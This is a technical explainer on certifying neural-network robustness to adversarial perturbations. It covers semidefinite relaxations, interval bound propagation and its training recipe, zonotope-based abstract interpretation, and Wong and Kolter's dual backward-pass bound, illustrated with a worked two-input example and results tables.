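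Training with the semidefinite bound mattered more than how tight the bound was on networks trained without it. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained the same architecture in four other ways: normally, with penalties on two different matrix norms, and against PGD. The semidefinite bound was tighter than the corresponding norm bounds on every network, but it was still far too loose to be useful on the PGD-trained one, whose error under PGD was only 11%. The two networks trained with norm penalties had higher error under PGD than the 35% that the semidefinite network was guaranteed not to exceed under any attack.

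The semidefinite network's error under PGD attack was about 15% and its certified bound was 35%, so its true worst-case error could lie anywhere between the two. Raghunathan and colleagues suspected that their network did worse than Mądry and colleagues' larger one mostly because it had too few layers, not because the bound was loose. They noted that PGD training on the same small architecture did only slightly better under attack. But that is weak evidence that the 35% bound was tight, and tighter verifiers later showed that much of the 35% was due to looseness.

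The derivation does not extend directly to deeper networks. With one hidden layer, each term in the slope multiplies a sign $t_i$ by one ReLU derivative. With two hidden layers, each term multiplies the sign by a derivative from each layer. The matrix holds only pairwise products, so it has no entry for this product of three variables. A single convolutional layer would fit the formula, but convolutional classifiers usually have several layers. The experiments covered only fully connected networks.

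### A separate program for each input

Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, removed the depth limit by relaxing the activations themselves instead of the slope. A ReLU with pre-activation $\hat z$ and output $z$ satisfies

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z(z - \hat z) = 0.$$

The last equation forces $z$ to be either 0 or $\hat z$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. An input between $l$ and $u$ also satisfies $x^2 \le (l + u)x - lu$. However many layers the network has, these constraints only involve products of at most two variables. The new matrix $P$ therefore holds the products of all pairs of inputs and activations, and the relaxation again requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite.

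This version certifies the two-input network, with a lower bound of about 0.23. At the worst point of the relaxation, the entries for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 but the entries for their squares are 1, which is impossible for real numbers. This slack lets $z_2$ rise to $1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41$, where the network would give 2, so the bound is $1.2 - 0.4 \times 2.41 \approx 0.23$. If the verifier replaces the stable second unit with its linear formula, the bound rises to the exact minimum of 0.4.

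The triangle relaxation is tighter for a single ReLU, but the semidefinite constraint has an advantage with many units because it treats them jointly, ruling out combinations of activations that a linear program allows. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this advantage can be large. For one hidden layer of $m$ units with $d$ inputs and random weights of ±1, the linear program's upper limit on the sum of the activations is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite limit grows no faster than $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$.

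On 1,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.1, the new semidefinite relaxation reduced the certified error of the earlier 500-unit network from 35% to 20% without retraining. It also gave a certified error of 18% for a four-layer network trained against PGD, whose PGD error was 9%, while the linear program certified none of the images on that network. The semidefinite relaxation depended on interval bounds for the intermediate layers, and its certified error exceeded 90% without the constraints that use them.

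The semidefinite bound requires a new calculation for every image, which takes about 25 minutes on a four-core processor. At that rate, the full MNIST test set would take almost six months, and training with this relaxation would be infeasible.

### Larger networks

General-purpose solvers for these programs need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of units. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) estimated that such solvers would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 activations. They returned to the eigenvalue form of the dual, which lets a solver improve the bound step by step and stop at any time with a valid result. Each step takes a modest number of forward and backward passes through the network without storing the matrix, so memory grows only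 in proportion to the number of units.

They tested 500 images per network. The table converts their accuracies to errors, with a radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 units, trained with the 2018 slope bound | 2.4% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| MNIST, four layers, trained against PGD | 1.6% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional, trained against PGD | 0.9% | 4.8% | 12.2% |
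| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 25.8% | 47.0% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 19.7% | 36.0% | 67.2% |

The first row shows the network whose certified error was originally 35%. The samples differ, but its true worst-case error is probably close to 15%, so more than half of the original figure was due to the looseness of the bound. Dathathri and colleagues credit much of the improvement over the 2018 solver to replacing interval arithmetic with tighter bounds on the intermediate layers.

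The last row shows that the method is limited on larger networks. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, which has about 20,000 activations, the certified error is 31 percentage points above the PGD error, and Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap widened further as networks grew. The solver was also slow, taking up to 15 minutes per problem on the fully connected networks and up to three hours on the convolutional ones, using a graphics processor.

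### Work since 2025

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to get some of this tightness without the full matrix. It combines semidefinite relaxations with bound propagation, which carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network one layer at a time. The method adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program has a matrix entry for every pair of units.

The semidefinite bound addresses $\ell_2$ changes. Ordinary bound propagation handles these by first enclosing the $\ell_2$ ball in a box. With $n$ coordinates, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. This looseness doesn't arise for the $\ell_\infty$ radii used elsewhere in the early literature, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball is already a box.

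On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units, SDP-CROWN gave a certified error of 36.5% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 8/255, compared with a PGD error of 27.5%, and took 73 seconds per image. Bound propagation without the semidefinite step failed to certify 97.5% of the images. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN was faster than a full semidefinite verifier but less tight. It reached a certified error of 67.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while the full verifier reached 47%, one point above the PGD error, in about 18 minutes per image.

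Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks to have small Lipschitz constants. Without that training, the ellipsoids that SDP-CROWN uses to enclose the activations can become much too wide in some directions. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, replaced these ellipsoids with shapes that follow each layer's weights more closely. They report that verified accuracy on five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without that training rose by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, again for $\ell_2$ changes. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, studied when a semidefinite relaxation gives the exact answer, but only for single-layer networks.

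## How does interval bound propagation work?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper limit for each unit, one layer at a time. It keeps only these two numbers per unit, whereas a semidefinite relaxation keeps a matrix entry for every pair of units. For the two-input network, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.4. This is closer to the true minimum of 0.4 than the norm product (−2.4) or the semidefinite slope bound (−1.6), but it is still negative, so it is not a certificate. IBP matters mostly as a training method, because it takes little compute and training can adapt a network to it.

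### The rules for each layer

Suppose each input to a layer lies in an interval with centre $\mu_j$ and radius $r_j$. If the layer computes $Wz + b$, the centres and radii of its outputs are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Output $i$ is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Moving input $j$ from its centre to the right end adds $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and the radius is the sum of these amounts.

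Interval bound propagation passes an interval $[l, u]$ through a ReLU by applying the ReLU to each endpoint, which gives $[\max(l, 0), \max(u, 0)]$. These are the lowest and highest possible outputs because a ReLU never decreases as its input rises. The same method works for other activations that never decrease, such as the sigmoid.

Gowal and colleagues represent each interval by its centre and radius in the linear layers, because this takes two matrix products instead of the four that end points would need. They then switch to end points, which suit the activations. A full set of bounds therefore takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

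In the two-input network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The two hidden units have weights 1 and 1, so their pre-activations have centres 0 and 2, both with radius 2. That gives the intervals $[-2, 2]$ and $[0, 4]$, and after the ReLUs $z_1$ lies in $[0, 2]$ and $z_2$ in $[0, 4]$. The margin is $z_1 - 0.4 z_2 + 1.2$, which is smallest when $z_1$ is at the bottom of its interval and $z_2$ is at the top:

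$$0 - 0.4 \times 4 + 1.2 = -0.4.$$

For any radius $\epsilon$ up to 1, the same steps give $0.4 - 0.8\epsilon$, so IBP certifies this network at any radius below 1/2, while the norm product certifies it only up to 1/7.

When IBP bounds the margin directly, as it does here, its lower bound is always at least as high as the norm product's. The norm product assumes that every unit in a layer can move as much as the unit with the largest sum of absolute weights. IBP uses each unit's own sum and also accounts for the ReLUs, which cut off any part of an interval below zero.

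### Where the looseness comes from

Each of these steps is exact for a single unit, but the last step introduces error when it combines the two units. Both depend on $x_1 + x_2$, and interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so the lower bound of −0.4 comes from $z_1 = 0$, $z_2 = 4$, a pair that no input can produce.

In deeper networks, the loss of precision can grow with every layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja et al., 2019) illustrates this with a rotating square. A linear layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees leaves its size unchanged, but intervals can only describe upright boxes, and the smallest upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt 2$ times as wide. The next layer rotates that larger box, so the width grows by the same factor again. After eight such layers, the true set is back in its original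 position, but the interval box is 16 times as wide as it should be. In interval arithmetic, this is called the wrapping effect.

An ordinary network has many layers that mix their inputs in this way, so its interval bounds are usually far too wide to certify anything. IBP became useful when researchers found a way to train networks whose intervals stay narrow.

### The training recipe

Gowal and colleagues introduced their recipe in 2018 and published it again in 2019 as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. The recipe changes how the last layer is bounded, how the loss uses the bound, and how the task gets harder during training.

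A simple way to bound the margin is to compute an interval for each class's score and subtract the rival's upper limit from the true class's lower limit. This counts shared units twice. Suppose the two scores in the example are

$$f_y = 1.5 z_1 + 1.2, \qquad f_j = 0.5 z_1 + 0.4 z_2,$$

which give the same margin as before. The intervals for the scores are $[1.2, 4.2]$ and $[0, 2.6]$, so the bound on the margin is $1.2 - 2.6 = -1.4$. It assumes that $z_1$ is 0 in one score and 2 in the other. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the two rows of weights first and applying the interval rule to the difference, which brings the bound back to −0.4. They call this step elision. It costs little, because the last layer of a classifier is usually small.

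The bounds then go into the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends only on the margins:

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so replacing each margin with its lower bound gives an upper limit on the loss anywhere in the ball. Gowal and colleagues describe the same calculation in terms of worst-case scores, where the true class gets its lowest possible score and every rival gets its highest. There may be no single input that produces all these scores, so the limit may be too high, but it is never too low.

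Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and this worst-case loss,

$$L = \kappa\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell_{\text{worst}}.$$

For the two-input network at radius 1, treated as a two-class classifier, the clean loss at the centre is $\log(1 + e^{-0.4}) \approx 0.51$. The worst-case loss from the interval bound is $\log(1 + e^{0.4}) \approx 0.91$, so with $\kappa = 1/2$ the training loss is about 0.71. The true worst-case loss equals the clean loss, 0.51, because no point in the ball has a lower margin than the centre. The gap between the true worst-case loss and the interval bound comes entirely from the looseness of the intervals, and training can reduce it only by changing the weights.

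The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls to 1/2 or 0, whichever gives the better network. Over the same period, the radius rises linearly from zero, where the two losses are identical, to its final value. On MNIST, the radius stays at zero for the first 2,000 of 60,000 training steps and then rises over the next 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the rise takes 50,000 of 100,000 steps, and the whole run makes 3,200 passes (epochs) through the training images.

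The final training radius can be larger than the target radius, at which the network has to be robust. For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained with a radius 10% above the target. On MNIST, the network with the lowest certified error at radius 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and the one with the lowest certified error at 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Gradually increasing the radius matters most. On MNIST at radius 0.4, every network trained without this increase failed. The best was 11.35% accurate, which is the score for answering "one" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test digits are ones. In an untrained network, the intervals at full radius are so wide that they hide any difference between images, and the easiest way to lower the worst-case loss is probably to give every image the same output. Starting with a small radius keeps the bounds tight enough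 for the network to learn the digits first.

Gowal and colleagues then tested the other parts, keeping the gradual rise in every test. They compared cross-entropy with a softplus loss from earlier work, which sums a separate term, $\log(1 + e^{-m_j})$, for each rival. The table shows the median certified error from IBP over ten runs on MNIST at radius 0.4. The small, medium and large networks have two, four and five convolutional layers.

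| Training loss | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus with elision | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy with elision | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Every figure used elision at test time, so the differences come from training alone. Cross-entropy helped networks of every size, likely in part because it puts most of its weight on the rivals with the lowest margins, whereas softplus treats each rival separately. Training with elision helped the small network a good deal but made almost no difference to the large one when the loss was cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues take this as a sign that a network with more capacity can adapt to a loose bound by itself.

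### Penalising wide intervals

The recipe worked but was slow and easily disrupted. When Morawiecki and colleagues reimplemented it on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 4/255, the large network's clean error soon fell to about 20%, but its certified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. On MNIST, raising the radius 2.5 times as fast as the original schedule prevented the small network from training at all.

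They also measured the widths of the intervals in the hidden layers. In successful runs the widths settled down even though nothing in the loss mentioned them, and in failed runs they did not. So they added the widths to the loss:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \kappa)\,\ell_{\text{worst}} + \sum_k \|u_k - l_k\|^2,$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper limits for layer $k$. Each layer now receives a direct signal to keep its intervals narrow, instead of one that has to travel back from the final scores.

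With this penalty, the MNIST network trained successfully on the faster schedule. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the certified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 percentage points lower than with plain IBP. The final results were less consistent, so the evidence for better final networks is weaker than the evidence for faster and steadier training. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the large network's certified error was 59.16% with the penalty and 52.37% without it. On the small MNIST network, the penalty raised the clean error from 2.62% to 7.24% and did not improve the certified error. Morawiecki and colleagues, who had kept the original schedules, suspected that the largest networks had learned quickly and then overfitted.

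In principle, the penalty can also fall without the network becoming more robust, because multiplying all the weights by a small number shrinks the margins along with every interval. A measure of relative width would avoid this.

### A better start and a shorter warm-up

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied why IBP needs a long warm-up, the period in which the radius rises. They found that interval bounds explode in an untrained network and that IBP training then switches off too many ReLUs.

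The explosion comes from the usual way of choosing random starting weights, which keeps ordinary signals at a steady size. An ordinary signal is a sum of positive and negative terms that partly cancel, so a sum of $n$ terms grows roughly like $\sqrt n$. Interval widths are all positive and never cancel, so their sum grows like $n$. A ReLU halves the width on average at the start. From one layer to the next, the expected width therefore grows by the factor

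$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit and $\mathbb{E}|W|$ is the average absolute weight. With the common Xavier initialisation this factor is $\sqrt n / 4$. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per unit, so a single layer made the intervals about 45 times as wide.

Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$. The average absolute weight is then $2/n$, which makes the growth factor exactly 1.

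ReLUs cause trouble because a unit that is off over the whole ball always outputs zero. Its interval has no width, so switching units off is an easy way to tighten the bound. But a unit that is off for every image contributes nothing to the classification and receives no gradient that could switch it back on. A short warm-up makes this problem worse.

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each layer's pre-activations to a steady mean and variance. Earlier certified networks used it in some layers at most, but Shi and colleagues put it after every hidden layer and compute the shift and scale from the unperturbed images. This moves the interval centres towards zero, so units are less likely to be permanently off.

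They also add two penalties during the warm-up. One limits the average interval width $\Delta_i$ in each of the $m$ hidden layers relative to the width $\Delta_0$ at the input:

$$L_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\Big(0,\; \tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

The tolerance $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and a layer adds to the penalty only if its intervals are more than $1/\tau$ times as wide as those at the input. The other penalty compares how much the always-on and always-off units contribute to each layer's mean and variance, and it grows if one group dominates. Both penalties fade to zero as the radius reaches its final value. The tightness penalty needs batch normalisation to work well, because otherwise training could again lower the penalty just by shrinking the network's outputs.

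Shi and colleagues tested these changes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by training a seven-layer network for 160 epochs, one twentieth as many as Gowal and colleagues used. The certified errors are averages over five runs.

| Changes to plain IBP | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation, convolutional layers only | 57.21% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation, all hidden layers | 53.80% | 67.01% |
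| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| The same, with both penalties but the old initialisation | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| All changes | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Full batch normalisation accounted for more than half of the improvement. Nearly all of its benefit came from normalising the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalised. The new initialisation didn't help by itself. Shi and colleagues note that it makes the network's outputs vary less, which may hurt early in the warm-up, when the radius is small and training is close to ordinary. Combined with the penalties, the initialisation lowered the certified error by about 0.8 points. They also found it more useful in deeper networks, where the explosion is worse.

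### Intervals as a form of abstract interpretation

IBP is abstract interpretation with boxes, though other shapes can also pass through a network layer by layer. Computer scientists developed abstract interpretation in the 1970s to prove facts about programs. An analyst chooses a family of shapes, called an abstract domain, and a rule for each operation, called an abstract transformer. The rule takes one shape and returns another that contains every result the operation could produce from points in the first, so a proof about the final shape holds for every real output.

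Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied this theory to neural networks in *AI2*. Their analyser, also called AI2, was the first sound analyser to handle convolutional and max-pooling layers, and they ran it on networks with up to 53,000 units. They write each layer as a set of linear functions with conditions attached, one function for each state of a ReLU. Any domain with rules for linear functions and for such conditions can then be used to analyse the network.

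In one demonstration, AI2 checked an image of an 8 in which each of 84 bright pixels could take any brighter value up to the maximum. This allows more than $10^{1154}$ images in 64-bit arithmetic, and AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network labels them all as 8. The set is still much smaller than an $\ell_\infty$ ball because the other 700 pixels cannot change.

Gehr and colleagues considered boxes, polyhedra and a family in between, zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points

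$$c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1,$$

where $c$ is the centre, the vectors $g_i$ are the generators, and the numbers $e_i$ vary independently. Each coordinate is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the same $e_i$, a description that *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses. Coordinates that share an $e_i$ move together, which a box cannot express. A linear layer maps the centre to $Wc + b$ and each generator to $Wg_i$, with no loss of precision. To find the range of one coordinate, the verifier adds up the absolute values of that coordinate in all the generators, which gives the largest distance from the centre.

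An example from AI2, which *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) also uses, shows the difference. The inputs are the four points $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,2)$, and the aim is to prove that $2x_1 - x_2$ is at least −2 for all of them. Its true minimum is −1. The smallest box around the points allows $x_1 = 0$ together with $x_2 = 3$, so its lower bound is −3 and the proof fails. The points also lie in the zonotope

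$$x_1 = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2, \qquad x_2 = 2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3.$$

Substituting gives $2x_1 - x_2 = 0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$. Part of the $e_1$ term cancels, so the lower bound is −2, which is just enough for the proof.

### A zonotope for the two-input network

The ReLU is harder, because the exact output of an unstable unit is not a zonotope. AI2 splits the zonotope into the part where the unit is on and the part where it is off, applies the right linear function to each, and encloses the results in a new zonotope. It can also keep the two parts separate. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example of a robust network that two zonotopes can verify but one cannot. Keeping every part separate would result in the same case-by-case search that exact solvers use.

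Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, used a more direct rule in a verifier called DeepZ. For an unstable unit with pre-activation $\hat z$ and bounds $l < 0 < u$, they enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$z = \lambda \hat z + \mu + \mu\, e_{\text{new}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ul}{2(u - l)}.$$

The new number $e_{\text{new}}$ also lies between −1 and 1 and accounts for the error of the approximation.

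In the two-input network, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$. The second hidden unit is stable, so $z_2 = 2 + e_1 + e_2$ exactly. The first has $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are both 0.5 and

$$z_1 = 0.5(e_1 + e_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_3.$$

The margin is then

$$z_1 - 0.4z_2 + 1.2 = 0.1(e_1 + e_2) + 0.9 + 0.5e_3,$$

and its lowest value is $-0.2 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.2$. The zonotope certifies the network, because it records that both units depend on $e_1 + e_2$, and most of that shared part cancels in the margin.

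Zonotopes are sometimes looser than intervals. The band around the ReLU extends below zero, so the zonotope allows $z_1$ to be as low as −1, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If the margin were $z_1 + 0.1$, intervals would give a lower bound of 0.1 and certify the network, while the zonotope would give −0.9. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

DeepZ also handles sigmoid and tanh activations, and its results remain sound under floating-point rounding, which is not guaranteed for Reluplex. But zonotopes require more computation than boxes, as *PaRoT* (2020) notes. An $\ell_\infty$ ball around an MNIST image starts with 784 generators, every unstable unit can add another, and each linear layer must transform all of them.

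### Training with abstract domains

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) turned abstract interpretation into a training method called DiffAI. The rules for boxes and zonotopes consist of ordinary arithmetic, so the final bound is differentiable with respect to the weights, and gradient descent can train the network on it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that the same approach does not work for polyhedra, because their activation rule calls a separate linear-programming solver that provides no gradients.

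DiffAI trained networks with boxes before Gowal and colleagues did. Their version of IBP uses the same interval arithmetic, but it replaces DiffAI's softplus loss with cross-entropy, elides the last layer and follows the gradual schedule.

To limit the computation that zonotopes require, DiffAI also uses a hybrid zonotope, which gives each unit a centre, coefficients on a shared set of generators and a separate error radius. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) later applied this hybrid to deeper networks. A linear layer multiplies the shared part by $W$, as for a zonotope, and the separate radii by $|W|$, as for a box. The error from an unstable ReLU can go into that unit's own radius, so the number of generators need not grow with depth. However, later layers treat this error as independent wherever it appears, so some of the wrapping effect returns.

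## How do dual bounds and random projections work?

The dual bound for the two-input network is 0.2, which is enough for a certificate and equals the zonotope's result. Wong and Kolter derive the bound from a linear program, but they don't have to solve it, because a single backward pass through the network gives a valid lower bound on the margin. This pass is much like the one that computes gradients in training. Later work used random projections to estimate the part of the calculation that took the most computation, which made it possible to train larger networks.

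### The triangle and the linear program

Between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the graph of a ReLU is a line with one bend. The smallest convex set that contains it is a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u}{u - l}(\hat z - l).$$

Planet already used this relaxation inside its exact search. The triangle's area is $|l|u/2$, so doubling both limits quadruples it. This is one reason accurate pre-activation bounds matter so much.

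Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. The variables are the inputs and all the activations, and the constraints describe the ball, the linear layers and the triangles. The LP bound is the minimum of $c^\top \hat z_k$ under these constraints, where $\hat z_k$ holds the final scores and $c$ has a 1 for the true class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere.

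In the two-input network, the first hidden unit has $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper edge of its triangle is $z_1 = 0.5\hat z_1 + 1$. The margin, $z_1 - 0.4z_2 + 1.2$, rises with $z_1$, so at the minimum $z_1$ lies on one of the triangle's two lower edges. Those edges match the ReLU exactly, so the LP bound equals the true minimum of 0.4.

The program has at least one variable for every activation in the network, and each image needs a separate program for each rival class. Solving them all with a standard solver at every training step is impractical.

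### A bound from any choice of weights

Duality gives a lower bound on the minimum without running the solver. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem with one multiplier for each constraint. Under weak duality, any permitted choice of multipliers gives a value no higher than the true minimum, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but still valid.

The two-input network is small enough to show this by hand. The triangle's lower edges require $z_1 \ge 0$ and $z_1 \ge x_1 + x_2$. Multiplying the first inequality by $1 - \alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and adding them gives

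$$z_1 \ge \alpha(x_1 + x_2).$$

This is a line through the origin that never rises above the ReLU. The second unit is stable, so $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 + 2$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m \ge (\alpha - 0.4)(x_1 + x_2) + 0.4.$$

The right-hand side is linear in the inputs, and its lowest value over the ball is $0.4 - 2|\alpha - 0.4|$.

| Slope $\alpha$ | Coefficient of each input | Lower bound on the margin |
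|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

All four bounds are valid, but only slopes between 0.2 and 0.6 certify the network. A slope of 0 gives the same bound as IBP, because it uses only the fact that $z_1$ is never negative. At the best slope, 0.4, the inputs cancel and the bound is exact.

### The dual as a backward pass

In a deep network, every unstable unit needs a slope, and the effect of each one has to be carried back to the input. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of the whole linear program can be written as a network that runs backwards. It starts from $\nu_k = -c$ and repeats two steps for each layer. The first multiplies by the transposed weights, $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$. The second passes each entry through the ReLU layer:

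$$\nu_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the unit is always off,} \\ \hat\nu_{i,j} & \text{if it is always on,} \\ \dfrac{u_{i,j}}{u_{i,j} - l_{i,j}}[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_+ - \alpha_{i,j}[\hat\nu_{i,j}]_- & \text{if it is unstable.} \end{cases}$$

Here $[a]_+ = \max(a, 0)$ and $[a]_- = \max(-a, 0)$. For stable units, this is exactly how ordinary backpropagation treats a ReLU.

Because the pass starts from $-c$, a negative $\hat\nu$ means that the margin rises with the unit's output. Minimising the margin then pushes the unit towards the lower edges of its triangle, and the slope $\alpha$ can take any value from 0 to 1. If $\hat\nu$ is positive, the margin falls as the output rises, so the upper edge matters instead, and its slope is fixed at $u/(u - l)$.

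The pass ends with a vector $\hat\nu_1$ that has one entry per input coordinate. The lower bound on the margin is then

$$J = -\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i \;-\; x^\top \hat\nu_1 \;-\; \epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \;+\; \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \sum_{j\ \text{unstable}} l_{i,j}[\nu_{i,j}]_+ .$$

The first term collects the constants that the layers add, and the second is the contribution of the unperturbed input. The third subtracts the largest reduction a perturbation can cause, since moving coordinate $i$ by up to $\epsilon$ changes a linear function by at most $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of that coordinate's coefficient. The last term applies to units whose upper edge is in use. It subtracts the edge's height above the origin, $-ul/(u - l)$, weighted by the unit's effect on the margin.

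For the two-input network, we treat the margin as the only output, so $c = 1$ and $\nu_3 = -1$. The margin's weights are 1 and −0.4, so $\hat\nu_2 = (-1, 0.4)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first unit's entry becomes −0.5. The second unit is always on, so its entry stays 0.4. Both units have weight 1 on each input, so each entry of $\hat\nu_1$ is $-0.5 + 0.4 = -0.1$.

The constants contribute $1.2 - 0.4 \times 2 = 0.4$. The centre of the ball is zero, so the second term is zero. The third term subtracts $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, and the last term is zero because the unstable unit's entry is negative. The result is $J = 0.2$, which is a certificate.

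The last term would matter if the margin were $3 - z_1$. Then $\hat\nu$ for the unstable unit is 1, the upper edge halves it to 0.5, and the last term is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$. Each input has a coefficient of 0.5, so the third term subtracts another 1, and $J = 3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. This bound is exact, because $z_1$ can reach 2.

### Why the slope is fixed

Wong and Kolter set every $\alpha$ to $u/(u - l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper edge, instead of searching for the best slopes. In the example, this slope is 0.5. Positive and negative entries then shrink by the same factor, so the step through a ReLU layer multiplies by a diagonal matrix $D_i$ with entries 0, 1 or $u/(u - l)$. This makes the whole backward pass linear, and both their algorithm for the pre-activation bounds and the later random projections depend on that linearity.

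Fixing the slope loosens the bound, from 0.4 to 0.2 in the example. For a unit with a negative $\hat\nu$, a slope strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the solution of the linear program sets the unit's pre-activation to exactly zero. Wong and Kolter expected this to be relatively rare, so the fixed slope is usually a compromise between 0 and 1 rather than the best choice for a particular unit. The two-input network is an exception because its margin is lowest where $x_1 + x_2 = 0$.

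Even with the fixed slope, the bound certifies this network at any radius below 1.2, compared with IBP's limit of 1/2. The bound equals $0.4 - 0.2\epsilon$ up to a radius of 1. Beyond that, the second hidden unit also becomes unstable and the bound equals $1.2 - \epsilon$, which reaches zero at a radius of 1.2.

### Pre-activation bounds, layer by layer

The backward pass requires the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit before it can start. The same formula gives these bounds, because $J$ is a lower bound on any linear function of a layer's pre-activations, not only on the margin. If $c$ selects a single unit, $J$ is a lower bound for that unit, and if $c$ selects it with a minus sign, $-J$ is an upper bound.

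The calculation goes forward through the network, one layer at a time. The first hidden layer's bounds are exact and the same as in interval arithmetic. They determine that layer's triangles, which the formula needs to bound the second layer. The second layer's triangles then help to bound the third, and so on.

Suppose the margin of the two-input network were the pre-activation of a unit in another hidden layer. Its true range is 0.4 to 1.6. Interval arithmetic gives −0.4 to 3.2, so the unit would seem unstable and need its own triangle relaxation. The dual bound gives 0.2 to 1.6, which proves that the unit is always on. Tighter bounds in one layer can therefore remove the relaxation error from the next.

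Since the slopes are fixed, the algorithm doesn't have to repeat the full backward pass for each layer. It stores the matrix products it has already computed and extends them one layer at a time. But it must keep a row for every input coordinate and every unstable unit, so in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the network's size. Wong and Kolter identified this as the part of their method that scales worst.

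### Training with the dual bound

The training loss uses the lower bounds on the margins, as in IBP. Every step of the calculation, including computing $l$ and $u$, is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network.

Wong and Kolter first showed this on a toy problem. They placed 12 points with random labels in a square, at least 0.16 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance, so that the balls of radius 0.08 around them did not overlap. An ordinary network with four hidden layers of 100 units classified the points, but its decision boundaries passed through some of the balls. Training the same architecture with the dual bound produced a certificate for every point.

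On MNIST, training sometimes got stuck, depending on the random starting weights. All the runs that failed at radius 0.1 succeeded when the radius started at 0.05 and rose to 0.1 over the first half of training. IBP training depends on a similar but much longer increase in the radius.

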